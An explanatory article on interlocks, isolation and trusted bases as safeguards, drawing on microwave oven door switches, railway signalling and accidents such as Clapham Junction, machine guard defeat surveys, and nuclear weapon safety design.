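# Interlocks and isolated critical components as safeguards against dangerous actions

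## What interlocks, isolation and trusted bases are

An interlock is a device or logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. Isolation is a barrier that stops other parts of a system, and energy or data from outside it, from affecting a critical component except through a controlled path. Engineers use both wherever a machine can take a dangerous action, meaning one that can lead directly to serious harm. Examples are clearing a railway signal, arming a warhead, switching on a radiotherapy beam and, for an AI agent with access to a company's computers, deleting the company's files. Both techniques shrink the trusted base, which is the set of parts that have to work properly for people to stay safe.

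A household microwave oven has examples of all of this, and few enough parts to go through one by one.

### The oven door

A tube called a magnetron produces the microwaves, which reflect off the metal walls of the cooking cavity until the food absorbs them. Microwaves heat human tissue in the same way as they heat food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the ovens, and its *Microwave Ovens* lists skin burns and cataracts among the effects of high exposure. The oven must therefore produce no microwaves while the door is open, and this requirement takes priority over cooking. It is a critical requirement, a statement about the world that must hold even when other functions fail.

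Microwave ovens meet this requirement with switches that the door latch operates. At least one switch is in series with the transformer that powers the magnetron, so the transformer's current has to pass through that switch. A dirty relay in the controls therefore cannot turn the oven on while the door is open, according to the textbook excerpted in O'Reilly's *Consumer Electronics*.

Because a switch can stick, the section *Microwave ovens* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires ovens made after October 6, 1971 to have "a minimum of two operative safety interlocks". A safety interlock, as the section defines it, is meant to prevent the generation of microwave energy "when access to the cavity is possible". The failure of any single mechanical or electrical component must not disable all the interlocks. The oven must also have a means of monitoring one or both of the required interlocks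 that, if they fail, causes the oven "to become inoperable and remain so until repaired".

A monitor is a component that checks what another component does or proposes and can block or replace it. In a microwave oven, the monitor is usually an extra switch and a fuse. According to Electrolux's service manual *Microwave Oven MID SOLO* (2011), the latch switch must break the circuit as the door opens, and the monitor switch closes a moment later. If the latch switch has opened, closing the monitor switch has no effect. If the latch switch's contacts have stuck together, the monitor switch completes a short circuit and the fuse blows. The oven then won't work until someone repairs it. Panasonic's *Primary/Secondary Latch Switches; Short Switch* instructs the repairer to replace both latch switches, the monitor switch and the power relay as well as the fuse.

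An oven that no longer runs is in a safe state, a condition a system can fall into without causing harm. Whether a state is safe depends on which requirement it has to meet. The high-voltage capacitor in the Electrolux oven stays charged for about 60 seconds after the oven is switched off. This charge doesn't matter to a cook, but it could electrocute a repairer.

The monitor and fuse turn a fault of commission (doing something the oven should not, such as heating with the door open) into a fault of omission (failing to do something it should, such as heating the soup). Engineers judge such a safeguard partly by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act when needed, and partly by how often it causes a spurious trip, which is when it acts although there is no danger.

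### Ways round the switches

Complete mediation means that every request for a dangerous action passes through the check. A microwave oven with two interlock switches and a monitor lacks this property if current can reach the transformer by another route, as happened in at least one oven. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, an old FDA notice to manufacturers, describes the case. A bare snap-on connector worked loose, touched the neighbouring terminal and became welded to it. That terminal drew power from the supply line through the timer, ahead of the interlocks, so the oven could run with its door open, and excessive microwave exposure followed. After the manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, the FDA's radiological bureau concluded that the incident was isolated. One remedy suggested in the notice was to separate the terminals ahead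 of the interlocks from those behind them by more than the length of any loose wire.

Engineers call anything that disables or gets around an interlock a bypass. People can create one deliberately, but it can also result from maintenance, software or accidental wiring errors. Britain also reported three ovens in use that ran with the door open because they were miswired, and several factory workers who were exposed while testing miswired ovens.

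Isolation protects a component from outside interference while leaving a controlled path to it, which in an oven interlock is the door. Under the federal rules, at least one interlock on an assembled oven must be beyond the reach of any part of the human body and of any object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres. It must also be concealed, unless the design prevents anyone who can get at it from operating it. If the interlock is magnetic, a test magnet strong enough to lift 4.5 kilograms must not trigger it from outside.

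Corrosion can also disable interlock switches. A later notice in the same FDA series described a laboratory worker who heated corrosive chemicals in a household oven. Vapour got into all three of its safety switches. A spring fractured in the primary interlock, a contact came away in the secondary one, and the monitor's spring turned brittle. The oven could then run with its door open, and the worker was exposed to high levels of radiation. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A second switch helps only against failures that affect the switches separately.

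A microwave oven can also release a brief burst of microwaves as its door opens. For years the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up brief, unexplained radio signals, mostly in office hours. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) traced them to the site's microwave ovens. When the team heated a mug of water and opened the door before the cycle ended, they detected three signals at the exact moments of opening. Repeated trials produced signals about half the time. They explain that the magnetron gives off a short burst as it shuts down, which the metal box would contain if the door were still closed. Opening the door triggers the interlock but removes the isolation at the same moment. Petroff and colleagues treat the bursts as a nuisance to astronomers and make no claim of danger, but the interlock does not strictly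 ensure that no microwaves escape when the door is open. The law limits the power of escaping microwaves to 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, measured 5 centimetres or more from the oven, with a stricter limit of 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale.

### Which parts have to work

The table lists what the open-door requirement depends on, based on the incidents. The failures in its last column come from Britain's notices and later notices in the series.

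| Part | What it has to do | A recorded failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latch and switch mounts | Move the switches fully and in the right order | On a few models, a repairer could set a switch so that it never opened |
| Interlock switches | Break the circuit | Corrosive vapour destroyed a spring and a contact |
| Monitor switch and fuse | Disable the oven if an interlock sticks | The same vapour left the monitor switch permanently open |
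| Wiring | Leave no path round the switches | A loose connector welded itself to a live terminal |
| People who build and repair ovens | Connect, adjust and test all of the above | Improper servicing left some ovens in breach of the standard |
| Users and surroundings | Keep tampering and corrosive vapour away from the switches | A laboratory put a kitchen oven to a use for which it was unfit |

This is the oven's trusted base for that requirement. A trusted base is the set of parts, including people and surroundings, that together are enough to meet a requirement no matter how all the other parts behave. If one switch sticks, the other still cuts the power, so the requirement is still met. Both switches stay on the list because the protection is lost if they fail together and the monitor also fails.

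The rest of the oven can fail without violating this requirement. The lamp, fan, turntable, display and keypad are all outside the trusted base, and in the simplest designs the timer software is too. If that software crashed with the heating command stuck on, opening the door would still cut the power.

However, ManualsLib's *Door Interlock Switches*, a page from a General Electric service manual, describes an oven whose primary interlock system includes a power relay mounted on the control board. For this oven, the analyst must ask what could hold that relay closed before putting the whole board on the harmless list.

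Regulators have made this kind of distinction for decades. Under the FDA's *Guide for Preparing Reports on Radiation Safety of Microwave Ovens* (1985), a manufacturer that significantly changed the door seal, the cavity or the position of the interlocks had to file a new product report before selling the oven. Changes that could not affect leakage or how the interlocks and monitor worked needed only an update to the annual report. The FDA has since exempted oven makers from all product reports except the first.

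Which parts must work depends on the safety requirement. To keep microwaves in while the door is shut, the oven needs intact seals and cavity walls, and a metal mesh gasket around the magnetron. These parts matter little once the door is open. When repairers left the gasket out of two ovens, leakage exceeded 70 milliwatts per square centimetre, fourteen times the limit.

Another reasonable requirement is that the oven should start only when somebody starts it. Consumer Reports (2026) found at least 28 complaints, from January 2023 to April 2026, about Toshiba-brand microwave ovens that switched themselves on. Eight of the owners said the oven also added cooking time while running, and one reported a fire. These are owners' accounts, and the cause is not established. If they are right, this was a fault of commission that a door switch could not prevent, because the door was shut. The trusted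 base for this requirement includes the keypad and the control software. Some ovens have a separate safeguard against the consequences. The Electrolux model, for example, has a thermal cut-out above the cavity that shuts the oven down at 125 °C, in case a wrong setting or a failed control unit sets the food alight.

### Trusted and trustworthy

*Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, Wagner's lecture notes on computer security, defines a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves. Calling a component trusted in this sense is closer to a warning than to the praise it would be in everyday speech. A component is trustworthy if people would be justified in expecting it to work correctly. The system's design determines which components are trusted, but judging whether each one is trustworthy requires evidence about that component.

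A component is trusted if a system's safety depends on it, even if the component is faulty. The door switch in every microwave oven is trusted in this sense because it protects people from microwaves. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *General Electric Recalls Microwave Combo Wall Ovens Due to Fire Hazard* covered about 92,000 built-in ovens in which the door switch could overheat and ignite nearby plastic. Adding a safety component also adds a part that can fail, sometimes in a way unrelated to its purpose.

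Wagner gives three properties to aim for in a trusted base. Nothing should be able to bypass it (complete mediation), nothing outside should be able to tamper with it (which calls for isolation), and people should be able to verify that it is correct. How easily they can verify it depends mostly on its size. At the industry error rates Wagner cites, 1 to 5 defects per thousand lines of code, a trusted base of 100,000 lines would contain 100 to 500 defects.

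### One purpose behind several techniques

In their 2010 paper *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases*, MIT computer scientists Kang and Jackson observed that isolating critical components, using interlocks and performing end-to-end checks share one goal, "reducing the size of a trusted base". An end-to-end check tests the final result, so nobody has to rely on every step that led to it. The Electrolux manual describes a simple one, in which the user heats a cup of cold water in the oven for two minutes and sees whether it is hot. Measuring leakage after a repair works the same way. It can reveal a missing gasket even if nobody watched the repair, but it relies on the meter and the person reading it.

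The other two techniques each remove a different item from the list. Wiring a door switch in series with the transformer removes the timer software, and concealing the switch removes tampering by hand. The nearest software equivalent of the series switch is a kernel, a small component through which all access to protected resources or devices must pass.

Testing and proof take so much work that no project can apply them thoroughly to every part of a large system. With a small trusted base, engineers can concentrate that work on the parts whose failure could be fatal.

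A small trusted base is not necessarily reliable, so Kang and Jackson ask whether a proposed base is sufficient for the requirement, which they check with a formal model, and how much confidence its members deserve. Reducing the base also has drawbacks. In a companion paper, *Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases* (2010), they note that a kernel needs enough information to recognise a dangerous request, that checking every request slows the system down, and that designers may have to give up functions to keep the critical part simple.

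The designer's guarantee is also limited. Kang and Jackson describe the guarantee from end-to-end checks as "bad things do not happen", which is weaker than a guarantee that good things do. An oven that blew its fuse every time the door opened would meet the open-door requirement but be useless, so its owner would have a reason to tamper with it. Blokhintsev, a user of the repair site iFixit, had lost four fuses in a couple of weeks because flimsy plastic supports were letting the monitor switch close before the power switch had opened, instead of after. Blokhintsev judged the double protection unnecessary and removed the monitor switch. Blokhintsev reports that the oven now works without problems, but it no longer has the part that would blow the fuse if the power switch stuck.

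## Mechanical interlocks on railways and machines, from 1856

The interlock on an oven door depends on one condition, whether the door is shut, but safety at a railway junction depends on a combination of settings. Points are the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. A signal that is safe to clear when the points lie one way can cause a derailment or a collision when they lie the other way. Railway engineers therefore built interlocks that prevent dangerous combinations of signals and points.

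### The lever frame

A signaller in a mechanical signal box works a row of levers called a lever frame. Rods connect some of the levers to points, and wires connect others to signals. A lever is "normal" in its resting position and "reversed" once pulled. A signal shows stop while its lever is normal.

John Saxby, a carpenter who worked for the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, received the first patent for interlocking points and signals in June 1856. His apparatus moved the points and signals together. Later frames let the signaller move them only one at a time and in a correct order.

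Many of these frames use tappet locking. Each lever slides a flat steel blade with notches cut into its edges, and small wedge-shaped blocks can slide crosswise between the blades. When the signaller pulls a lever, the sloping side of a notch pushes a block sideways into a notch in another lever's blade. The solid edge of the first blade then holds the block there, so the other lever cannot move.

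For example, three levers can control a junction where a main line and a branch merge into one track. Lever 1 clears the signal for trains from the main line, and lever 3 clears the one for trains from the branch. Lever 2 works the points, which connect the main line when the lever is normal and the branch when it is reversed. Each lever has two positions, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations.

| Lever 1 (main signal) | Lever 2 (points) | Lever 3 (branch signal) | Result |
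|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | Safe: both signals at stop |
| Reversed | Normal | Normal | Safe: main line clear, points set for it |
| Normal | Reversed | Normal | Safe: both signals at stop |
| Normal | Reversed | Reversed | Safe: branch clear, points set for it |
| Reversed | Reversed | Normal | Struck out: main line clear, points set against it |
| Normal | Normal | Reversed | Struck out: branch clear, points set against it |
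| Reversed | Normal | Reversed | Struck out: both signals clear |
| Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Struck out: both signals clear |

The designer now writes a locking table that leaves only the four safe combinations.

| Lever | The signaller can pull it only if | While it stays reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (main signal) | Lever 2 is normal | Lever 2 cannot leave normal |
| 2 (points) | Lever 1 is normal | Lever 1 cannot leave normal, and lever 3 is free to move |
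| 3 (branch signal) | Lever 2 is reversed | Lever 2 cannot leave reversed |

Two locks enforce the whole table. The lock between levers 1 and 2 removes the two combinations in which both are reversed. The lock between levers 2 and 3 removes the two in which lever 3 is reversed while lever 2 is normal. The signals need no lock between them, because clearing both would require lever 2 to be in two positions at once. To change from a main-line train to a branch train, the signaller has to put lever 1 back, then pull lever 2, then pull lever 3, so both signals are at stop while the points move.

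A half-pulled lever could leave a gap in the protection. In 1868 Saxby patented an improvement in which squeezing the catch on a lever's handle locks the conflicting levers before the lever itself moves. Other levers become free only after the signaller has finished the stroke and released the catch. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway alone had 13,000 interlocked levers.

Nobody could list every combination of levers for a large station. The frame at Spencer Street in Melbourne, probably the largest ever built, had 191 levers, which could be set in about 3 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Designers instead wrote the locking one lever at a time, and the correctness of the table depended on their care.

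The locking also acts only on the levers, which move the points through rods. If a rod breaks, lever 2 can be normal while the points are set for the branch. Railways therefore fit detectors at the points, which hold the signal at stop unless the rails have moved fully across. The frame does not protect points that are worked by hand. At Wrawby Junction in Lincolnshire in 1983, a signaller worked points by hand after an equipment failure and did not secure them. A freight train hit the side of a passenger train, and one passenger died.

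### Armagh and the law of 1889

British railways adopted interlocking unevenly until a disaster in Ireland led Parliament to act. On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion with about 940 passengers stalled on a steep climb near Armagh. The crew decided to divide the train and take the front part on first. The train's continuous brakes worked only while the engine supplied the vacuum, so the carriages left behind had little more than a hand brake. They rolled back into a following train, which staff had sent after a set time without knowing whether the line ahead was clear. Eighty people died and 260 were injured.

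The Regulation of Railways Act received royal assent on 30 August, eleven weeks later. It let the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, order any company to interlock its points and signals. The Board could also order block working on passenger lines, which admits one train at a time to each section, and continuous brakes that apply automatically if the connection along the train breaks.

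At Armagh, block working would have kept the second train back, and self-applying brakes would probably have held the carriages. Interlocked points would not have saved the passengers. Self-applying brakes are a good early example of a designed safe state, because a vacuum keeps them released and losing the vacuum stops the train.

### Track circuits that fail to stop

The track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872, detects trains, which a lever frame cannot do on its own. A battery at one end of an insulated length of track sends a small current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay's contacts closed, and the circuit for the green light runs through those contacts. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the current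 takes this shorter path. The relay then opens and the signal turns red.

A flat battery or a broken wire also drops the relay, so the signal shows stop and trains are late. Signal engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves the signal showing clear when it should show stop. Rust on little-used rails can cause one by insulating the wheels, so railways add treadles there, which are devices that passing wheels press down. A stray wire can also cause one by feeding current to a relay that should have none. Engineers can guard against this by double switching, which means passing both the supply and return sides of a circuit through contacts, so that it usually takes two stray wires to produce a false clear.

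Repairing a right-side failure can cause an accident. In March 1938 a signal at Waterloo on London's Northern line kept showing danger when the line was clear, causing growing delays. A technician who did not know the layout and had no signalling diagram made a temporary repair. A train then ran into the back of another near Charing Cross, slightly injuring twelve people. Ten weeks later a wiring error produced a false green light on the nearby District line, and six people died.

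### Clapham Junction

In late 1988 British Rail was replacing old signalling near Clapham Junction in London. On 27 November a technician connected a new wire to a relay but left the old one attached at its other end, and pushed the loose end aside without cutting it back or insulating it. On 11 December other work in the same relay room disturbed the old wire, and it touched its former terminal again. Because the circuit did not have double switching, this one wire was enough to let current reach the relay without passing through the contacts of the track circuit, so a signal could show clear with a train standing beyond it.

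At 8:10 the next morning a crowded train ran into the back of one that had stopped, then struck an empty train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and 484 were injured.

The relays worked as designed. Safety also depended on every wire that could reach the relay and on everyone who handled those wires, so a list of trusted parts that included only relays, signals and track would have missed the cause. A public inquiry led by the barrister Anthony Hidden found that the technician had taken one day off in thirteen weeks. Nobody had done an independent wire count, which would have revealed the extra connection. The technician was part of the trusted base, and rest and an independent check could have helped make the work trustworthy.

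### Guard switches and trapped keys

On a factory machine, the dangerous action is usually movement. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how to interlock the guards that protect people from it. An interlocking guard prevents the hazardous movement from starting until the guard is closed, and opening the guard while the machine runs triggers a stop command. A heavy blade may keep turning for some time after that command, so the guard on such a machine also needs a lock that holds it shut until the danger has passed.

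The standard sorts guard switches by how they detect the guard. The simplest respond to any object that presses them or comes close enough. Others need a coded actuator, such as a specially shaped tongue or a radio tag fixed to the guard. Low-level coding has up to nine variants and high-level coding has more than 1,000. More variants make it harder to find a substitute that works. ISO also defines direct opening action, in which the moving actuator forces the contacts apart through rigid parts. Such a switch does not need a spring to open it, unlike the door switches that corroded in the laboratory's microwave oven.

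Trapped keys enforce an order of steps without any wiring between the places they protect. Suppose a fence with a locked gate surrounds a machine. The machine's circuit breaker holds the gate key while the power is on. A worker opens the breaker, which releases the key and locks the power off. The worker then opens the gate with the key, and the gate lock traps it while the gate is open. Nobody can restore the power, because unlocking the breaker requires the same key. The worker also takes a second key, the personnel key, from the gate lock and carries it inside the fence. Until that key is back in the gate lock, nobody can lock the gate and free the first key.

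The method also comes from the railways. In 1875 James Edward Annett, who worked for Saxby's old employer, patented a key that could unlock either a siding's points or the apparatus protecting the main line, but never both at once. This protection depends on there being only one key. ISO therefore lists uncontrolled spare and master keys, along with coins, string and adhesive tape, as readily available objects for defeating an interlock.

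### How often workers defeat guards

ISO uses "defeat" to mean bypassing a protective device with bare hands, ordinary tools or objects lying around, in a way that a designer could reasonably foresee. German accident insurers studied the extent and causes of defeat between 2003 and 2005, mainly in metalworking. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) calculated from the study's 940 questionnaires that 14% of protective devices were permanently out of action and another 23% temporarily.

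These figures are averages of people's estimates, and nobody counted the devices. The full German report comes from the insurers' association now called DGUV. About 65% of its respondents were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the rest were other people on training courses. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower estimate, just under a third. A press statement on DGUV's website gave the 37% of protective devices as 37% of machines, which is a different quantity because one machine can have several devices. The statement also described "the great majority" of the defeated machines as recent models with the CE mark, by which manufacturers declare that a product meets European rules. The report's figure for the mark is about half.

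Inspectors also examined 202 defeated machines in detail. They came across these on routine visits, so the sample probably overrepresents easily visible tampering. Typically, someone had plugged a detached actuator into the switch, or had bridged or removed the switch. The tampering took about 12 minutes on average, and in three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a special tool or key.

When DGUV asked the 940 respondents in an open question why people defeated guards, 43% of the answers concerned time: faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Among machines whose guards were defeated for automatic running or setting up, roughly 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In more than two thirds of cases, workers who had defeated a guard for a particular task left it defeated for automatic running. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.53 on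 a scale from 1 to 6, and inspectors rated it at 4.23. The machines had 27 recorded accidents and 13 near misses, though tampering was not necessarily the only cause.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* covers 839 people, mostly safety professionals, who answered an open invitation at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. They estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. More than half thought the practice had declined over ten years.

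The two surveys do not establish a decline, because the earlier one covered devices in metalworking and the later one covered machines across many industries. The later survey's estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6% of machines, which gives little sign of improvement in the sector where the insurers began.

People's reasons for defeating guards have changed little. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), all tasks in which a worker needs to see the machine move. Movable guards, which usually carry an interlock, were defeated most often, with 45.4% of respondents reporting that people defeated them frequently or permanently. Only 14.9% reported this for light barriers and similar devices, which obstruct the work less. Overrides in chemical plants raise related problems.

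Half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the tampering. Where managers tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere, and they reported accidents from defeated guards about twice as often (36.8% against 17.9%). This is a correlation in an opinion survey, and firms with awkward machines might have both more tampering and more tolerant managers. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 injuries a year. DGUV asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so that figure could not have come from the survey alone.

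### What the rules require

The relevant clause in ISO 14119, "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", puts system design before additional measures that make defeat harder. This order fits the German evidence. A machine with a setting-up mode, in which it moves slowly and only while the operator holds a button, gives the operator less reason to tape down a switch. The usual additional measures are hiding the switch, fixing it with screws that only turn one way, and using coded actuators. Five safety practitioners in Quebec tried a bypass-assessment tool, inspired by the standard, on 18 machines in four plants and rated it at 82% for satisfaction. The rating does not measure whether fewer workers then defeated the guards.

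ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The current edition dates from 2024, and *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue entry from the British standards body BSI, lists a European version from 2025 with a 2026 amendment. The binding rules are in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). According to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive.

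Under the EU regulation, guards must not be easy to bypass, a requirement that *Defeating of safeguards*, a guide from the consultancy IBF Solutions, highlights for designers. Where possible, guards must also let workers do essential jobs without removing them or disabling the protective device. If a component of an interlocking guard fails or is missing, the machine must stop or stay off. The regulation also covers wiring mistakes of the kind that caused the Clapham collision, although it does not govern railway signalling. If a faulty connection could be dangerous, the design must make it impossible, or the parts must at least carry information about the correct connection.

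The regulation defines a safety component as a part, which may be software, whose failure endangers people but which the product does not need in order to function. This helps explain why workers so often disable safety components, since the machine still works without them and often runs faster.

### Computer-based interlockings and proof

Computers began to replace relays and levers in 1978, when a computer-based interlocking went into service in Gothenburg. British Rail followed in 1985 with its Solid State Interlocking, in which three processors run the same logic and the system acts on the majority result. This protects against the failure of one processor but not against a mistake in the program or the site data, which all three share, so engineers need other evidence that the logic is correct.

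Formal verification provides some of that evidence by proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a stated requirement. The proof for the three-lever junction has two steps. The first shows that the junction is safe when all levers are normal. The second shows that every movement the locking allows from a safe combination leads to another safe combination. By induction, no sequence of movements can reach a dangerous combination. A large interlocking needs software for this proof because it has far too many combinations to check one at a time.

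*Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on how to explain failed proofs, works through a fragment of such a problem. The requirement is that the interlocking shows a proceed signal only when it is safe to do so. Engineers first write this requirement without reference to any particular track layout, then add a description of a station's track sections, signals and routes. They combine the result with a model of the actual interlocking to get a complete problem for the prover. A failed proof needs explaining because it may point to a dangerous fault, or only to a combination of states that the real system could never enter.

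Repeating the work for each station takes a lot of effort. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues have applied parameterised verification, which aims to cover a whole family of configurations with one proof, to a railway protection system. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In November 2025 some of the same researchers presented a formal analysis of a signalling block at a railway safety conference in Pisa. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) builds on this line of work, which goes back to the 1990s.

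All these proofs concern models. A proof of the relay logic at Clapham would not have covered the loose wire, which bypassed sound logic. Site data also needs checking, because a correct program can still send a train into danger if a signal's location is recorded wrongly. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) covers data for the European Train Control System, which supervises how far and how fast trains may go. It describes an industrial process for checking the data against rules written in B, a language for mathematical specifications, and a plan to add large language models to that process.

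## Isolation in nuclear weapons, from 1961

A proof that an interlocking is correct assumes that the wiring matches the drawings. A plane crash or fire can change the wiring, and US nuclear weapons were in a number of crashes and fires during the Cold War. The weapons' designers needed safeguards that would still work after an accident had melted, crushed or reconnected parts of a weapon.

### Goldsboro and Bunker Hill

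On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises a report written the next month by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. The breakup started the fuzing sequence, an important step towards arming, in both bombs. The first parachuted down with little damage, and its arm/safe switch, which was set to safe, prevented a nuclear explosion. The second fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's switch to armed but also damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation.

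Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* quotes a 1969 memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the first bomb. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them, and the fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones pointed out that weapons had flown with this kind of switch enabled by shorted wires or human error.

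The accident defeated several safeguards at once because it resembled a bombing run. Some weapons had sensors that closed a circuit only after they detected the right acceleration or air pressure. A bomb that falls by accident can go through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing on ice at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. It hit a concrete electrical box and caught fire. Parts of the weapons burned, and contamination stayed in the immediate area. The bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock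 and stray electricity to occur together or in the worst possible sequence.

### What fire does to a switch

Early nuclear weapons used a simpler form of isolation, in which the crew kept the nuclear material in a removable capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often during the flight. Without the capsule, an accident could set off the conventional explosive but not cause a nuclear detonation. However, nobody can insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight, and the military wanted weapons that were ready at once. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon and relied on switches to keep it safe. Small motors running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply operated most of these switches, so a loose wire carrying 28 volts could also operate them.

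In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia tested how weapon hardware behaved. Circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. Analysts had assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, and had built elaborate computer models on these assumptions. The group displayed its specimens to managers and visiting officials in a "burned board room".

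*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes the basic mistake as relying on charred insulation or melted solder to act as a safety device in an accident. A part that happens to fail safely in one fire may fail dangerously in another. Sandia's engineers decided to rely only on parts they had designed to fail in a known way.

### One in a billion and one in a million

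They also needed a clear target. By the late 1960s different agencies were calculating different quantities, for one weapon or all weapons, and over a year or a lifetime. Some agencies multiplied the chance that an accident would cause a detonation by the small chance of an accident, which made the result look better.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the question in a letter. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

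- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in the normal conditions of storage and operation
- one in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.

A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The second target assumes that the accident has already happened, so a low rate of bomber crashes does not help meet it.

According to the National Security Archive, the goal of the policy review of that period was an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The lifetime target of one in a billion per weapon is roughly consistent with this goal. Ten thousand weapons would have a combined lifetime risk of one in 100,000, or about one in three million per year if they last 30 years.

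### A barrier, a lock and a part that melts

Sandia's answer was a design approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which rests on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation begins with an exclusion region, the space that contains the parts needed for a nuclear detonation. A barrier around this space keeps out electrical and other energy that could set them off. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, so the barrier needs an opening that designers can control. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that fills this opening and blocks energy until it receives a particular signal.

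The second principle, incompatibility, requires that signal to be one that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A 28-volt supply is unsuitable because 28-volt wiring runs throughout aircraft, so designers instead use a coded sequence called a unique signal.

A hot enough fire melts even a steel barrier, so the approach also requires inoperability. A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and that fails permanently at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. It is commonly a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators and contains materials that melt at a low temperature. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor should melt while the barrier and the strong links are still intact. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to one between an ice cream bar and a steel lock.

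Donnell defines assured safety by this order of failure. Isolation must hold until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. The definition's main advantage is that it isn't tied to a particular accident. If the weak link always fails first, a designer doesn't have to predict how hot a fire will get.

A weapon typically has two strong links in series to protect against accidents, plus a further safeguard for normal conditions. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both strong links fail is one in a million, and the chance that all three safeguards fail is one in a billion. Suppose a road accident brings down a power line and destroys the ordinary switch. The two strong links still block the current. If the wreck then catches fire, the strong links will eventually soften, but the weak link should melt before they do.

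Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of this arrangement, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor failed. Energy could also bypass the strong link by reaching the detonator cables where they left the protected firing equipment. A later strong link therefore worked at the detonator.

### The unique signal, step by step

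Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a maze in which every junction has two exits and nobody can turn back. The signal consists of two kinds of event, A and B, which could be a short and a long electrical pulse. It works as follows:

1. The strong link starts in its locked position, with the correct pattern of As and Bs cut into steel teeth inside it.
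2. An event arrives. If it matches the first position in the pattern, the mechanism advances by one step.
3. If it does not match, the mechanism locks in a safe state and ignores everything that follows.
4. The same happens at each later position. Only after the last correct event does the strong link let energy through.

The standard pattern has 24 events. A source that produces As and Bs at random with equal probability has a 1/2 chance of matching each event, so its chance of producing an n-event pattern is (1/2)ⁿ. For n = 24, this is 1 in 16,777,216, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Half of all such attempts lock the switch at the first event, and three quarters lock it by the second.

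A random input would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a ten-step pattern, close to the target for one safety subsystem. The designers chose 24 steps partly because they did not trust the assumption that inputs would be random.

### Unknown does not mean random

Nobody can know every tendency that a weapon system's wiring, circuit layout and software will show in a fire. Spray and Cooper insist that "unknown and unknowable" tendencies differ from random ones. For example, a damaged system might produce far more As than Bs, or repeat itself.

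For instance, suppose the pattern were 23 As followed by one B. A random source would still have a chance of only 1 in 16.8 million. But a damaged circuit that produced an A with a chance of 23/24 at each step would generate the whole pattern with a chance of

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64. The bias makes an accidental match roughly 260,000 times as likely.

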